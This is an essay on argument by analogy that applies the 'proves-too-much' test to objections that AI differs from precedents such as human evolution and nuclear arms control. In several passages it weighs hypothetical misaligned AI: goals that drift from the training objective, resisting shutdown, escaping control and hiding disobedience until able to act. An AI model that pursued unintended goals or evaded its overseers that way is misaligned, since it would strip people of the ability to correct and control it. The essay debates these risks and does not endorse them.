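# The proves-too-much test for objections that AI is different from its precedents

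## Precedents, disanalogies and arguments that prove too much

The proves-too-much test checks a common kind of objection in debates about artificial intelligence (AI). People often draw lessons about AI from a precedent, such as human evolution, the control of nuclear weapons or the spread of electricity, and others object that AI differs from it in some way. Applying the test means checking how many other precedents the same difference would rule out. If these include precedents the objectors themselves rely on, the objection is flawed as it stands.

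In a typical exchange, A points out that humans did not come to care about what evolution selected them for (roughly, leaving copies of their genes) and concludes that AIs may not come to care about what their developers train them for. B answers, "AI is trained, not evolved."

B's sentence is true and sounds like a refutation. Whether it refutes A's argument depends on what that argument consists of and which part the sentence addresses.

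### The parts of an argument from precedent

Arguing from precedent is reasoning by analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* sets out the standard form of such arguments. The arguer starts with a source, the case we know about, and a target, the case we want to know about. The arguer lists ways the two are alike, notes that the source has some further feature, and infers that the target has the same feature or a similar one. In a stock example from 1785, the philosopher Thomas Reid noted that the other planets orbit the sun as Earth does, that they turn on an axis and that several have moons, and he thought it "not unreasonable" to suppose that living creatures inhabit them.

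When the target is AI, the source is a *precedent*, a known case from which someone infers something about AI. The *question at issue* is the specific question about AI that the precedent is meant to help answer. A's question is whether an AI's goals will match its training objective. The same precedent can be relevant to one question and irrelevant to another, so it helps to write the question down.

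The pattern also fits policy arguments. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews one by the philosopher Toby Ord, which starts from the fact that Soviet spies got through the Manhattan Project's security. Ord infers that key ideas about powerful AI would leak at a similar rate even from a project as closely guarded as Los Alamos, and that rival teams would stay close behind. He concludes that postponing safety research until just before the breakthrough would leave almost no time for it.

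| Part | Reid on the planets | A on evolution | Ord on secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known case | Earth | Human evolution | The Manhattan Project |
| Case in question | The other planets | AI systems | A future project to build very powerful AI |
| Similarities | Orbit the sun, turn on an axis, often have moons | A process shapes a mind by favouring whatever does well on some measure | Rivals compete for a decisive technology and try to keep it secret |
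| Question at issue | Do they support life? | Will the AI's goals match its training objective? | Could the leader keep its key ideas from rivals? |
| Conclusion | They may | They may not match | Not for long |

The similarities need some connection to the feature the arguer wants to carry across. Hesse, a philosopher of science whose 1966 work supplied much of the vocabulary used here, called the likenesses between two cases horizontal relations and the connections inside each case vertical ones. That Earth has a moon and Mars has moons is a horizontal relation. If having a moon helped a planet support life, that would be a vertical relation. Without some such link, the moons add nothing to Reid's argument. A also needs a vertical relation, namely that shaping a mind by its results tends to leave it with goals other than those results.

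Arguments also differ in how strong their conclusions are. Reid's conclusion was very weak, but two logicians still disagreed about his argument. Susan Stebbing found it "suggestive" because the conclusion was so weak, while John Stuart Mill seems to have rejected it because we knew so little about the other properties of planets that might matter. A's conclusion is also weak, only that AIs *may* not care about what developers train them for. An objection that would refute the claim that AIs will certainly have other goals could fail to refute A's.

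### What a disanalogy attacks

A *disanalogy* is a difference between AI and a precedent. Hesse called this a negative analogy. In her definition, as *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine* (2026) restates it, either one case has a property that the other lacks, or both have the property in different forms.

Proposals to govern AI through its hardware involve both kinds of difference. Some researchers want states to control advanced computer chips much as they control the uranium and plutonium used in bombs. Both are physical inputs that governments can in principle track, but chips would be harder for inspectors to detect because they give off no radiation. That is a shared property in a different form. Nuclear technology has no direct parallel to the release of a trained model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished system. Hatz takes both differences from work by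 Sastry and colleagues, who still support controls on chips. They borrow the logic of controlling inputs without claiming that chips resemble uranium in other ways.

Someone who points out a disanalogy questions the inference from the known case to AI, not the facts about the known case. When B says that AI is trained, B isn't disputing what humans care about or how they came to care about it. Someone who argued that people care a good deal about having descendants, and that evolution therefore did better than A supposes, would instead be disputing the known case itself.

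Disputing the history of a precedent has wider consequences than disputing whether it applies to AI. The Baruch Plan was an early American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose study Hatz also reviews, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to cement American dominance. They infer that AI proposals which lock in one nation's lead will not look fair to its rivals. A historian might reply that the Soviet Union would have rejected any plan. If the historian is right, the Baruch Plan no longer supports this lesson for any technology, including AI. Another critic might reply that private companies build AI, whereas governments built the bomb. That reply doesn't challenge the history, only whether the lesson applies to AI.

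A successful disanalogy also would not show that the conclusion is false. If B is right, A has lost one reason to think that AIs may end up with unintended goals, but there may be other reasons that B has not addressed.

### Proving too much

The standard example of an argument that proves too much is the eleventh-century dispute between the theologian Anselm and Gaunilo, a monk of Marmoutier, in Gaunilo's *In Behalf of the Fool* and Anselm's reply. Anselm had argued that God is the being than which nothing greater can be conceived, and that anyone who understands those words has such a being in mind, even someone who denies that God exists. A being that exists in reality is greater than one that exists only in the mind, so if this being existed only in the mind, we could conceive of a greater one, which contradicts the definition. Anselm concluded that God must exist. Gaunilo applied the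 same reasoning to a lost island more excellent than every other land. We understand the description, so the island is in our minds, and since a real island is more excellent than an imaginary one, the island must be real. Gaunilo wrote that if anyone tried to prove the island's existence to him this way, he would either take it for a joke or wonder which of them was the greater fool.

Gaunilo's island is a *parallel argument*, one that keeps another argument's pattern but changes the subject to show where the pattern leads. In *On Proving Too Much*, Mizrahi explains that an argument proves too much when a parallel argument leads to a false conclusion, which means something must be wrong with the original. He separates three readings of the charge, which differ over what is wrong. Gaunilo had views about where Anselm's reasoning failed, but his island argument doesn't depend on them. A reader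 who can't find the bad step can still see that the pattern, if sound, would prove that perfect islands exist.

Mizrahi quotes an older definition from a logic book that J. W. Gilbart published in 1857, which says an argument proves too much when it would also prove points "that neither of the disputants admit to be true." This definition is in one way more useful here, because it ties the charge to what the people in the dispute accept. Gaunilo could rely on the island because Anselm did not believe in it either. The parallel would have had no force against someone who believed in perfect islands.

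Anselm replied that his reasoning applied only to the being than which nothing greater can be conceived, and he promised that if anyone could adapt it to something else, he would find the lost island and hand it over. He also complained that Gaunilo had changed the argument by repeatedly writing of a being "greater than all other beings". Anselm pointed out that a proof about such a being would need a further premise that his own proof did not. Whether or not this rescues the proof, it is the right sort of reply to the charge, because it gives a reason to think that the two arguments are not parallel.

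People use the phrase "proving too much" for both a fault in an argument and the technique of pointing that fault out, and they often confuse the two. Slate Star Codex's *Proving Too Much* (2013), a blog post that did a good deal to popularise the idea, confuses them in its first sentence, which makes it seem that the critic commits the fallacy. In the post's example, someone says that you can't be an atheist because nobody can disprove the existence of God, and the critic answers that by the same reasoning you couldn't disbelieve in Bigfoot. When a reader asked how this could be a fallacy when it looked like sound logic, Scott Alexander, who wrote the post, agreed that he had blurred the distinction.

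The distinction matters because a critic can misuse the technique. Another reader of the post imagined a father who warns his daughter that her boyfriend is a bad influence because he is a criminal. She answers that this proves too much, since Martin Luther King was a criminal too. Her reply shows that breaking the law doesn't by itself make someone a bad influence, but it doesn't show that the boyfriend is good company. If he robs shops, her father can give that as his reason instead, and it wouldn't apply to King.

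If B's answer to A means that we can learn nothing about an AI's goals from evolution *because* AI is trained, B is relying on a general claim about which differences matter. That claim may also rule out precedents that B uses elsewhere, in which case B's objection proves too much.

### Why debates about AI run on precedents

Researchers study today's AI systems, but much of the argument concerns more capable systems that nobody has built. Because researchers can't experiment on those, people reason from other cases. Hatz found 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history alone. Policy proposals also draw on nuclear history, such as those for an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, or a government programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* catalogues 55 analogies that people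 have used for AI, including an evolutionary process, an agent, a brain, an alien, electricity and nuclear weapons.

Every one of these cases differs from AI somehow. A case that matched AI in all respects would be AI, and we would know as little about it. The Institute warns that an analogy can leave out a key trait of the technology or suggest one it doesn't have, and the catalogue shows how quickly a dispute can turn into an argument over which comparison to use. In lawsuits over image generators, the plaintiffs called the systems collage tools that store compressed copies of other people's pictures. Defenders answered that the systems store no such copies and are more like an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a painting. The second comparison makes it much easier to argue that training a model doesn't infringe copyright.

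Critics of the nuclear precedent can also easily find differences. Hatz lists the usual ones: AI has uses across the whole economy, it is software and hard to detect, private firms do much of the work, experts disagree about the risks, and the technology changes fast. She thinks the precedent can still be useful despite these differences. Nuclear history can supply concepts or examples of what to avoid, and we can also learn from finding that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. This is a fair defence of studying nuclear history, but it gives less support to A's argument that things will go with AI as they went before, because that argument needs the two cases to be alike in the respects that matter.

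Counting similarities for an analogy and differences against it does not settle whether the analogy holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects a rule of this sort because it "justifies too much". For example, "same colour as", applied to swans, and "same length as", applied to line segments, share a formal structure because both relations are reflexive, symmetric and transitive. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, so the rule would lend some support to the absurd idea that line segments of the same length do too. Differences can't simply be counted either, because some have no bearing on the conclusion.

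Courts face the same problem whenever a lawyer cites an earlier case. In 1932 the House of Lords held the maker of a bottle of ginger beer liable to a consumer who fell ill because there was a dead snail in it. It did so partly because she had had no chance to examine the contents. A later court extended the principle to an engineering firm whose careless repair caused a lift to collapse. A lift differs from a bottle of ginger beer in almost every respect, and these differences did not affect the result. But when a defective crane injured a workman, the principle did not cover him, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about its defects. That one difference changed the result because it removed part of the reason for the rule.

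B's difference, that AI is trained and not evolved, could be like the lift's or like the crane's, and we can't tell which from the sentence alone. When does a cited difference defeat a precedent, and when would it defeat every precedent if applied consistently?

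## How to run the test on an objection

A *bare objection* names a difference between AI and a precedent without explaining why it matters to the question at issue. Two examples are "AI is trained, not evolved" and "today's models aren't more capable than humans". A bare objection defeats a precedent only if no case that differs from AI in that way is evidence about the question. This general claim is the *relevance premise*. Objectors rarely state it, so whoever runs the test has to state it for them and then apply it to cases the objectors may not have considered.

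The test has five steps:

1. Fix the question at issue.
2. Write out the relevance premise.
3. List other precedents that bear on the question, including those the objector uses.
4. Check which of them differ from AI in the cited way.
5. Read the result.

The roles can also be reversed, with B relying on a precedent and A objecting to it. Suppose B says that language models, the systems behind chatbots, mostly try to do what their developers train them to do, and infers that much more capable AIs will too. A still thinks that such AIs may end up with other goals, and answers, "Today's models aren't more capable than humans."

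### Writing out the premise

The test starts with the question at issue, which here is whether the goals of a much more capable AI will match its training objective. It comes first because a difference can be decisive for one question and irrelevant to another. If A and B were discussing whether people could shut such an AI down against its will, A's answer would matter a great deal, because greater ability might let the AI stop them. It is less obvious why greater ability would change what an AI wants. Someone who hasn't separated the two questions may find A's answer convincing about the AI's goals because it is a good answer about shutdown.

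A's relevance premise is that any system that was not more capable than humans gives us no evidence about whether a much more capable AI's goals will match its training objective. This claim is much bolder than A's remark seemed.

In *Elements of Rhetoric*, a textbook that had reached its fifth edition by 1836, Richard Whately noticed that people often say they accept a fact but deny that it proves anything. He thought they were often denying a premise that the other side had left unstated, though they seemed to be attacking the reasoning. In his example, deists, who believed in God but not in revelation, argued that God had not sent Moses, because the law of Moses contains no doctrine of a life after death. Warburton, a theologian, agreed that the doctrine was missing but rejected the deists' unstated premise that a lawgiver sent by God would have been sure to reveal it.

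Like the deists, A states a true fact but leaves out the premise that connects it to the conclusion. B can't dispute that premise until someone states it.

A might protest that the remark was only about language models, not about "any system". But a reason should apply to every case that is the same in the relevant way. If lacking superhuman ability makes language models uninformative but not other systems that lack it, then A's real reason must be something else about language models, and A ought to say what it is.

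The premise should still be one that A would accept. If A meant that today's models tell us *less* about the question, not that they tell us nothing, the premise above is too strong, and refuting it would refute something A never claimed. The simplest way to avoid this is to ask A before going on.

### Choosing and checking other precedents

The list should begin with precedents that the objector relies on for the same question. A relies on evolution and has argued that humans did not come to care about what evolution selected them for. Other people's precedents are worth adding because they show how much the premise rules out, but they put less pressure on A.

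This problem came up in the comments on Slate Star Codex's post on proving too much. One commenter built a parallel argument that private property is objectionable because a rich man can leave a poor woman with little choice but prostitution. The commenter meant this conclusion to be absurd, but a Marxist replied that communists had been making the same point for a couple of centuries. The first commenter conceded that the parallel had no force against a Marxist, just as Gaunilo's island would have had none against someone who believed in perfect islands.

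The next step is to check each precedent on the list against the cited difference. The table does this for three differences that people cite against precedents for AI. "Yes" means that the precedent differs from AI in this way, so the relevance premise would rule it out. Each row compares AI with its counterpart in the precedent: humans for evolution, dogs for dog breeding, and weapons for arms control.

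| Precedent | "Was selected, not trained" | "Was not an agent" | "Was not more capable than humans" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human evolution | Yes | No | Yes |
| Dog breeding | Yes | No | Yes |
| A child's learning | No | No | Yes |
| Nuclear arms control | Ambiguous | Yes | Yes |
| Corporations | Ambiguous | Ambiguous | Ambiguous |
| Today's language models | No | Ambiguous | Yes, taken overall |

Corporations are an ambiguous case on each point. Competition eliminates some firms and spares others, which looks like selection, but managers also change a firm deliberately when they see its results. A corporation pursues aims and signs contracts, but only through people. A large corporation can design an airliner, which no single person could do, but it does this by employing thousands of people.

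Nobody selected or trained a nuclear weapon in the relevant sense. An objection to precedents that involved selection therefore doesn't apply to arms control, but an objection to precedents that didn't involve training rules it out. Such a small difference in wording can reverse the result, which is a good reason to write the premise down before looking at the cases.

The same language model may answer a single question or work for hours with software tools towards a goal that someone has set, and only the second looks much like agency. By "more capable than humans", A presumably means more capable at nearly everything, so A's premise rules out today's models, as A intended. Models do outdo experts at some tasks, but if that were enough, the premise would not rule out chess programs or pocket calculators either.

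The differences in the columns rule out different precedents. "Was selected, not trained" rules out evolution and dog breeding but leaves a child's learning and today's language models, because in both a single mind or system changes in response to experience. "Was not an agent" rules out nuclear arms control but leaves humans, dogs and children, which all pursue goals. Someone could make either objection and still have precedents to reason from.

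"Was not more capable than humans" rules out every row except, arguably, corporations. Choosing different rows would not have changed this much, because people have never dealt with anything more capable than humans at nearly everything. That capability is what is new about the AI that A and B are arguing about, and a difference that consists of what is new about a case will separate it from every precedent.

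Some rows are irrelevant to some questions. Arms control may help predict whether rivals will keep a treaty, but few people would consult it about whether an AI's goals will match its training objective. When testing a real objection, it is best to cross out the irrelevant rows before looking at the cells, because otherwise the premise will seem to rule out more than it does.

### Reading the result

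The inconsistency in A's position has a simple logical form. Let Q be the question at issue, and let D be the respect in which the objector says AI differs from the precedent, so that D(x) stands for how a case x fares in that respect. For A, D is ability compared with that of humans. Now take some other case s, and consider three claims:

1. For any case x, if D(x) is unlike D(AI), then x is no evidence on Q.
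2. D(s) is unlike D(AI).
3. s is evidence on Q.

Claim 1 is the relevance premise. Applied to s, it implies, together with claim 2, that s is no evidence on Q. This contradicts claim 3, so the three claims can't all be true.

For A, s is human evolution. A can't deny claim 2, because humans are not more capable than humans. So A has to drop the objection to language models, drop evolution as a precedent, or narrow the premise so that it no longer covers evolution, for instance by explaining how greater ability would affect an AI's goals. Where the cell for s is ambiguous, the objector can also deny claim 2. For example, if told that the premise rules out corporations, the objector can reply that corporations are more capable than humans in the sense that matters, and the dispute is then about what that sense is.

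Whately has an example with nearly the same structure. Suppose someone holds the principle that no testimony can establish a fact that doesn't agree with our own experience. By this principle, an Eastern prince was right to reject an account of ice as plainly false. But he was mistaken, so the principle is unsound. Like A's relevance premise, it is a rule for dismissing a whole class of evidence, so one good piece of evidence from that class is enough to refute it.

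The more precedents the premise rules out, the worse the result is for the objection, and the worst case is that it rules out all of them. Whately describes a similar argument by a Dr Campbell, that every correct syllogism is worthless because it assumes what it sets out to prove. Whately answered that this argument, if we admit it at all, applies equally to all reasoning. Anyone who reasons therefore has grounds to reject it. In the same way, anyone who has learned anything about Q from any precedent has grounds to reject an objection that rules out every precedent. A's objection comes close to doing that. A could still keep it by accepting that AI has no precedents, but would then have to give up evolution as a precedent too.

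A milder result is that the premise rules out only a precedent that the objector happens to favour. Whately mentions a satire in which Edmund Burke, writing as Lord Bolingbroke, a critic of the church, tried to show that Bolingbroke's arguments against religious institutions applied equally to civil ones. This is awkward for someone who wants to be rid of the church and keep the state, but a reader happy to be rid of both could accept the arguments without contradiction. Similarly, someone who says "AI is trained, not evolved" and elsewhere draws lessons from dog breeding contradicts themselves, but someone who argues only from the way children learn can make the same objection consistently.

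Consistency alone doesn't make an objection good. The objection "AI runs on silicon chips" would rule out every precedent in the table except today's language models. An objector who cites only language models as precedents would pass the test without giving any reason to think that silicon affects what a mind wants.

When an objector changes the premise in response to the test, the new premise is a different rule and needs its own test. Abraham Lincoln does this repeatedly in a one-page fragment on slavery, where he imagines someone claiming the right to enslave another man because one of them is white and the other black. If the lighter man may enslave the darker, Lincoln replies, then the opponent must himself be a slave to anyone with fairer skin. The opponent says he didn't mean colour exactly, but that whites are intellectually superior. Lincoln answers that he must then be a slave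 to the first man he meets with a better intellect. The opponent next appeals to interest, and Lincoln replies in the same way. The opponent's repeated changes also suggest that none of the stated reasons was the one that convinced him.

### The quick version

In conversation, one can skip the table and ask the objector to name a precedent that bears on the question at issue and does not differ from AI in the cited way.

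This puts the work on the person who made the objection, which is fairer than it may sound. Scott Alexander observes in a Slate Star Codex post that in a timed debate you only need an argument your opponent can't refute in the time available, which may be three minutes. Bare objections have this advantage, since A's took seven words and the reply has so far taken several pages. Alexander likes the charge of proving too much because it is equally fast, and he reports using it to deal with an argument in a book of moral philosophy in five seconds.

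If an objector answers "a child's learning", both people now have a precedent that the objector accepts, and they can discuss what it implies. If the objector can't think of a precedent, that is only weak evidence that the premise rules out too much, because people often fail to think of examples on demand.

B could reply to A ironically, with mock agreement, "Quite right, and so evolution tells us nothing either." Or B could reply with a conditional, "If that disqualifies language models, it disqualifies evolution too." Whately pointed out that these are two forms of the same argument. He thought that ridicule makes an argument more vivid, but warned that some people see the joke and miss the reasoning, while others miss the joke. Some readers had missed the irony in his own anonymous pamphlet, which purported to show that the accepted accounts of Napoleon were open to doubts like those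 sceptics raised about the Bible, and to much more plausible ones. The conditional form is safer, and it doesn't require B to pretend to believe something.

### Three meanings of the charge

Whately also wrote one of the earliest definitions in Mizrahi's short history of the phrase "proving too much". Mizrahi found that very little had been written about it, most of it in nineteenth-century textbooks. He quotes Whately from a 1963 printing and wrongly presents him as the more recent writer, though Whately's textbook was in print decades before the others. He also dates Henry Coppée's *Elements of Rhetoric*, an American textbook with the same title as Whately's, to 1850. The library record gives 1859 for both the printing and the copyright, and Coppée names Whately among his sources in a preface dated March 1859. Coppée's book therefore came out two years after the logic book by Gilbart that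 ties the charge to what the disputants accept.

Textbooks disagree about what the charge of proving too much establishes. For Whately, an argument proves too much when its premise implies an absurd conclusion, so the fault lies in the premise. Coppée wrote that the argument may also prove "another and an absurd conclusion", and that this invalidates the original conclusion. Walter's 1879 textbook classes proving too much as a way of missing the point and repeats the saying that "he that proves too much, proves nothing". Mizrahi thinks all these accounts are incomplete, because someone who makes the charge may mean that the argument has a false premise, that it gives inconclusive support, or that its form is invalid.

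Which of these applies to a bare objection is easier to see with A's objection set out in full:

1. Today's language models are not more capable than humans.
2. Any system that is not more capable than humans tells us nothing about whether a much more capable AI's goals will match its training objective.
3. So today's language models tell us nothing about this.

The parallel argument replaces language models with humans, as evolution shaped them. Its conclusion is that we can learn nothing about the question from human evolution, which A thinks is false.

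Suppose the charge is that A's argument has a false premise. The form is valid, so if the parallel argument has a false conclusion, at least one of its premises is false. Mizrahi infers that the original argument must have a false premise too, but this doesn't follow in general, because two arguments can have the same form without sharing any premises, and the false premise may occur only in the parallel. A defender of Anselm could say, for example, that Gaunilo assumed something false about islands. A defender of A's objection can't make this reply, because the relevance premise is word for word the same in both arguments and the parallel's only other premise, that humans are not more capable than humans, is true, so the relevance premise must be the false one.

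If the critic instead charges that the argument's form is invalid, the charge is correct about what A said. "Today's models aren't more capable than humans, so they tell us nothing" has a true premise, but its conclusion doesn't follow. Adding the relevance premise makes the argument valid, so a critic who stops at pointing out the invalid form has shown only that A left a premise unstated, as people do in nearly every argument.

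The charge of inconclusive support is the least definite. Mizrahi's outline of it starts by assuming that the original argument gives less than conclusive reasons and concludes much the same, so it isn't clear how much the parallel argument adds. He does say that an implausible parallel counts against the original. This may be a fair reply to an objector who offered the difference as grounds for caution. Such an objector never needed the relevance premise at full strength and can accept everything the test shows.

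So when someone offers a bare objection as a refutation, the charge is that the relevance premise is false. Whately's definition covers this case, even if Mizrahi is right that it doesn't cover every case.

### What follows when an objection fails

If the objector is right to accept the other precedent, an objection that fails the test has a faulty relevance premise. The test doesn't show whether the cited difference is irrelevant to the question or matters only in some cases or to some degree. As with Gaunilo's island, people can be sure that an argument is flawed without being able to find the flaw. The charge of proving too much can also be mistaken, and one post on the subject is titled *Arguments that arguments prove too much often prove too much*.

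People are more likely to go wrong by inferring too much from a failed objection. Coppée did this when he wrote that if an argument also leads to an absurd conclusion, its original conclusion is invalid. The original conclusion may still be true for another reason, as with the father's warning about the boyfriend.

Running the test on an objection can invalidate it but never counter it. *Good and Real*, a book that a Slate Star Codex reader quotes, says that *invalidating* an argument means showing that one of its steps or premises is faulty, while *countering* it means giving a separate argument for the opposite conclusion. Whately pointed out that an argument that someone has satisfactorily answered "ought merely to go for nothing", but that people tend to assume its conclusion is false as well, as if nobody could have any other argument for it. He thought this was why a weak advocate can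 harm a good cause.

If A's objection fails, B's precedent is as strong as it was before A objected, but it may still be a poor one. B has given no reason to expect that what holds for today's language models will hold for far more capable systems, and there may be other differences that A didn't mention. The test shows only that A can't use this difference to dismiss language models while relying on evolution. A could respond by giving up both precedents, since the test doesn't show that evolution is a good one either.

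An objector's inconsistency doesn't support the precedent, though the precedent's defenders sometimes treat it as if it did. Whately compared a similar manoeuvre to a drunkard who, when blamed for drinking, talks about how much worse it is to be a thief, "as if there were any need he should be either." If B replies to A only by attacking evolution, B has still not shown that we can learn from language models. A might also have a stronger objection about ability, such as that a system which can't yet get away with disobedience will behave well whatever its goals are. That would give a reason why the difference matters, and B would have to answer it on its merits.

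## Why naming a difference is weak evidence, and what makes it stronger

A didn't need to know how language models work to point out that today's models aren't more capable than humans. Most objections that only name a difference are as easy to think of. AI differs from every precedent in many ways, so people who dislike the lesson of one precedent can always find a difference to cite against it, and then another to cite against the next.

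### Arguments that can dismiss anything

A *fully general counterargument* is an argument that someone can use to dismiss any conclusion they dislike. The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People*. Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and the risks of AI, had noticed that teaching people about reasoning errors can make them reason worse, because they look for the errors only in people they disagree with.

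Yudkowsky knew a man who learned that experts are often overconfident and concluded that you can't trust them. The man said he preferred to assume things would continue as they had in the past, then made a long and doubtful forecast of his own without applying the lesson to it. Yudkowsky then told him how people use sophisticated arguments to defend what they already believe. The next time they disagreed, the man accused Yudkowsky of being a sophisticated arguer but didn't point to a flaw in anything he had said.

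Yudkowsky connects this with a 2006 paper by Taber and Lodge, who reported that people spent more time and effort attacking arguments against their views than arguments for them. People who knew a lot about politics were more prone to this because they had more material for counterarguments. In debates about AI, the best-informed people will likewise have the most differences to cite.

In a later discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, one reader doubted that knowing mathematics could do the same harm. You can accuse almost any opponent of some bias and the accusation will seem relevant, at least superficially, but it is hard to see how you would use algebra against everyone. Disanalogies are like biases because every precedent has some, and many of them sound important. The reply "AI is different" has the same form as "Humans are different", an entry in the essay's follow-up, *List of Fully General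 Counterarguments*, which claims that your argument applies only to you because you are special.

An argument that proves too much differs from a fully general counterargument because the fault is in the argument itself, which implies something false even if it is used only once. A fully general counterargument does harm when someone habitually uses it against unwelcome conclusions but forgets it when a welcome one comes along, as the man did with his forecast. An argument can also prove too much without dismissing everything. For example, "was selected, not trained" doesn't apply to a child's learning.

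A commenter on the list said that a fully general counterargument always proves too much. That is true if the arguer applies it consistently, because it would then dismiss some true conclusions. Showing that someone habitually uses such counterarguments is harder than testing a single argument, because the critic must look at what else that person dismisses and what they accept. Making this accusation can also become a habit, and the accusation is itself on the list. Another commenter replied that there is nothing wrong with making it when it is true.

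### How little a difference tells us

Experts are often overconfident, and AI does differ from evolution. These facts are weak objections because they would be true whether or not the expert was right or the precedent was informative. We can express this as probabilities, using invented numbers throughout.

Suppose B is unsure whether a precedent can tell us anything about the question at issue, and puts the probability at 0.5. Someone then names a difference between the precedent and AI. How far this should lower B's estimate depends on how likely people were to find a difference in each case. If the precedent is uninformative, they will certainly find one, so the probability is 1.0. If the precedent is informative, the probability is almost as high, say 0.99, because even the best precedent isn't AI. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence,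 gives B's new estimate:

(0.5 × 0.99) / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 1.0) ≈ 0.497

The estimate for B started at 0.50 and should still be about 0.50. Ten such differences would lower it only to about 0.47, even if each counted as separate evidence.

Now suppose someone checks whether the difference affects the mechanism that produced the precedent's outcome. Say they would find a connection with probability 0.2 if the precedent is informative and 0.8 if it isn't. The 0.2 allows for mistakes in the check and for mechanisms that would work despite the difference. If they find a connection, B's estimate falls to 0.2.

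| What happens | Probability if the precedent is informative | Probability if it is uninformative | B's estimate, starting from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone names a difference | 0.99 | 1.0 | About 0.50 |
| A check finds that the difference touches the mechanism | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| A check finds that it doesn't | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Merely naming a difference provides almost no evidence, because doing so has almost no chance of strengthening the precedent. Running the check could strengthen it, as the last row shows.

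These results depend on the starting estimate. If B had begun at 0.9, a check that found a connection would lower the estimate only to about 0.69. The results also depend on what people were looking for. The figure of 0.99 is the probability of finding any difference at all, and a particular difference specified in advance can be much stronger evidence. If B had said beforehand that a precedent is worthless unless the minds in it could disobey whoever shaped them, learning that they couldn't would be strong evidence against the precedent.

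Objectors sometimes fall back on saying that a difference is at least weak evidence, even if it isn't proof. One commenter on the list of fully general counterarguments proposed adding this reply to the list, and another suggested asking anyone who uses it for numbers. That is a good request when an objection only names a difference, because the probability of being able to name one is nearly the same whether or not the precedent applies.

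### Disanalogy on demand

In *But AI is Different*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, AgentMa (2026) accuses people who fear an AI catastrophe of relying on differences in this way. AgentMa thinks the case that AI poses an existential risk depends on the premise that AI is different. The post gives three exchanges in which sceptics argue from what has happened so far, and believers in the risk reply that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, would be different.

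| Subject | Sceptic | Believer |
|---|---|---|
| Control | We have controlled coerced populations for millennia, so we can control AIs | Slaves had limited power and broadly human goals, but a superintelligence would be more capable and more alien |
| Optimisation | Humans and chimpanzees don't strictly optimise for anything, so why expect AIs to? | With enough intelligence, a system will find something to optimise and workarounds that we can't foresee |
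| Self-improvement | AIs aren't improving themselves: no firm sacks its programmers to buy computing power, and the supply of that power limits progress | A system a step above us will get round limits that we think are binding |

AgentMa sees three moves behind these replies. Believers place superintelligence outside every group of known cases, assume that enough intelligence will overcome any obstacle, and describe the future system so loosely that it can differ from a precedent in whatever way their argument needs. AgentMa calls the third move "disanalogy on demand". No observation could count against a premise defended this way. AgentMa thinks this is why well-informed people with the same facts can put the risk at 0.01 or at 0.5.

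The complaint fits the exchange about self-improvement best. "A more intelligent system would get round it" could be said of any limit, including limits that believers accept, so believers have to explain how a system would get round this particular one. But evidence can bear on the subject. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI systems were starting to improve themselves across the industry. He is not a neutral source, but people can check his claim.

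AgentMa is less fair to the reply about control, which gives two plausible reasons slaves were controllable. If slaveholders kept control because slaves had little power, then greater power is a difference that bears on why control worked, and the reply is more than a bare objection. The believer still has to show that an AI would have such power and would want to use it.

AgentMa also claims that the premise proves too much, but uses the phrase more loosely than Whately or Mizrahi did, to mean that this kind of reasoning has a poor forecasting record. AgentMa quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who says the factions of the Russian Revolution argued intensely about the working class and the laws of history, but none anticipated what we now know matters far more for economic development, such as voluntary exchange and entrepreneurial innovation. AgentMa adds that people with full archives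 still can't agree on what ended slavery or how much the internet contributed to GDP. If we explain the past this badly, we should expect to do worse at predicting an unprecedented system by reasoning alone.

This argument also weakens the sceptic's case. The sceptic's claim that we can control AIs as we controlled slaves relies on some view of what kept slavery going, and it is hard to be sure of that if nobody can be sure what ended it. Luci, a self-described autonomous AI agent, made the general point in a comment on the Substack copy of *But AI is Different*. Luci argued that putting an unprecedented system into a class of known cases is as hard to justify as taking it out of one, so people who confidently do either make the same kind of error. That seems right. Luci also argued that the resulting uncertainty favours caution because the stakes are asymmetric. This needs a separate argument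 about the stakes, because the failure of either side's comparison doesn't show that they are asymmetric.

Another commenter, Vivek S, defended some of the believers' reasoning. He thinks the history of other technologies is a good guide to how AI will spread through the economy. Electricity, television, the internet and phones didn't automate all mental work, but he finds it dubious to conclude from this that AI won't, since there is "a much clearer mechanism" by which AI could do it. He accepts that reasoning without precedents goes wrong easily, and thinks no approach to these questions is especially good.

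### What the outcome depends on

People who defend a precedent can likewise dismiss any difference as irrelevant. *Analogy Bank for AI Safety*, a post about choosing comparisons for AI, gives an imaginary example. Someone argues that governments should regulate AI as they regulate cigarettes, because both may do more harm than good. An opponent points out that tobacco companies have a history of lying to the public, and the first speaker replies that such a history isn't a condition for regulation. The opponent then says that cigarettes are addictive and AI isn't. The first speaker answers that addiction is only one kind of harm that people can't meaningfully consent to, and that AI involves others.

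The exchange could go on for as long as the opponent can think of differences. To settle it, the two speakers would have to say what the case for regulation depends on. The first speaker begins to do this at the end by mentioning risks to which people can't meaningfully consent.

Davies and Russell, in *A Logical Approach to Reasoning by Analogy* (1987), worked out what form such a statement should take. Suppose Bob and John both own a 1982 Mustang GLX V6 hatchback. If John's car is worth about $3,500, Bob's probably is too. But if John's car is red, we can't infer that Bob's is red. The first inference is good and the second bad because a car's make, model, design, engine, condition and year determine its value but not its colour. The amount of similarity can't explain this, because the cars are equally similar in both cases.

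Davies and Russell call this kind of knowledge a *determination rule*. In its simplest form, P determines Q if cases that are alike in P are always alike in Q. They write the general version as

for all x and y, if F(x) = F(y), then G(x) = G(y)

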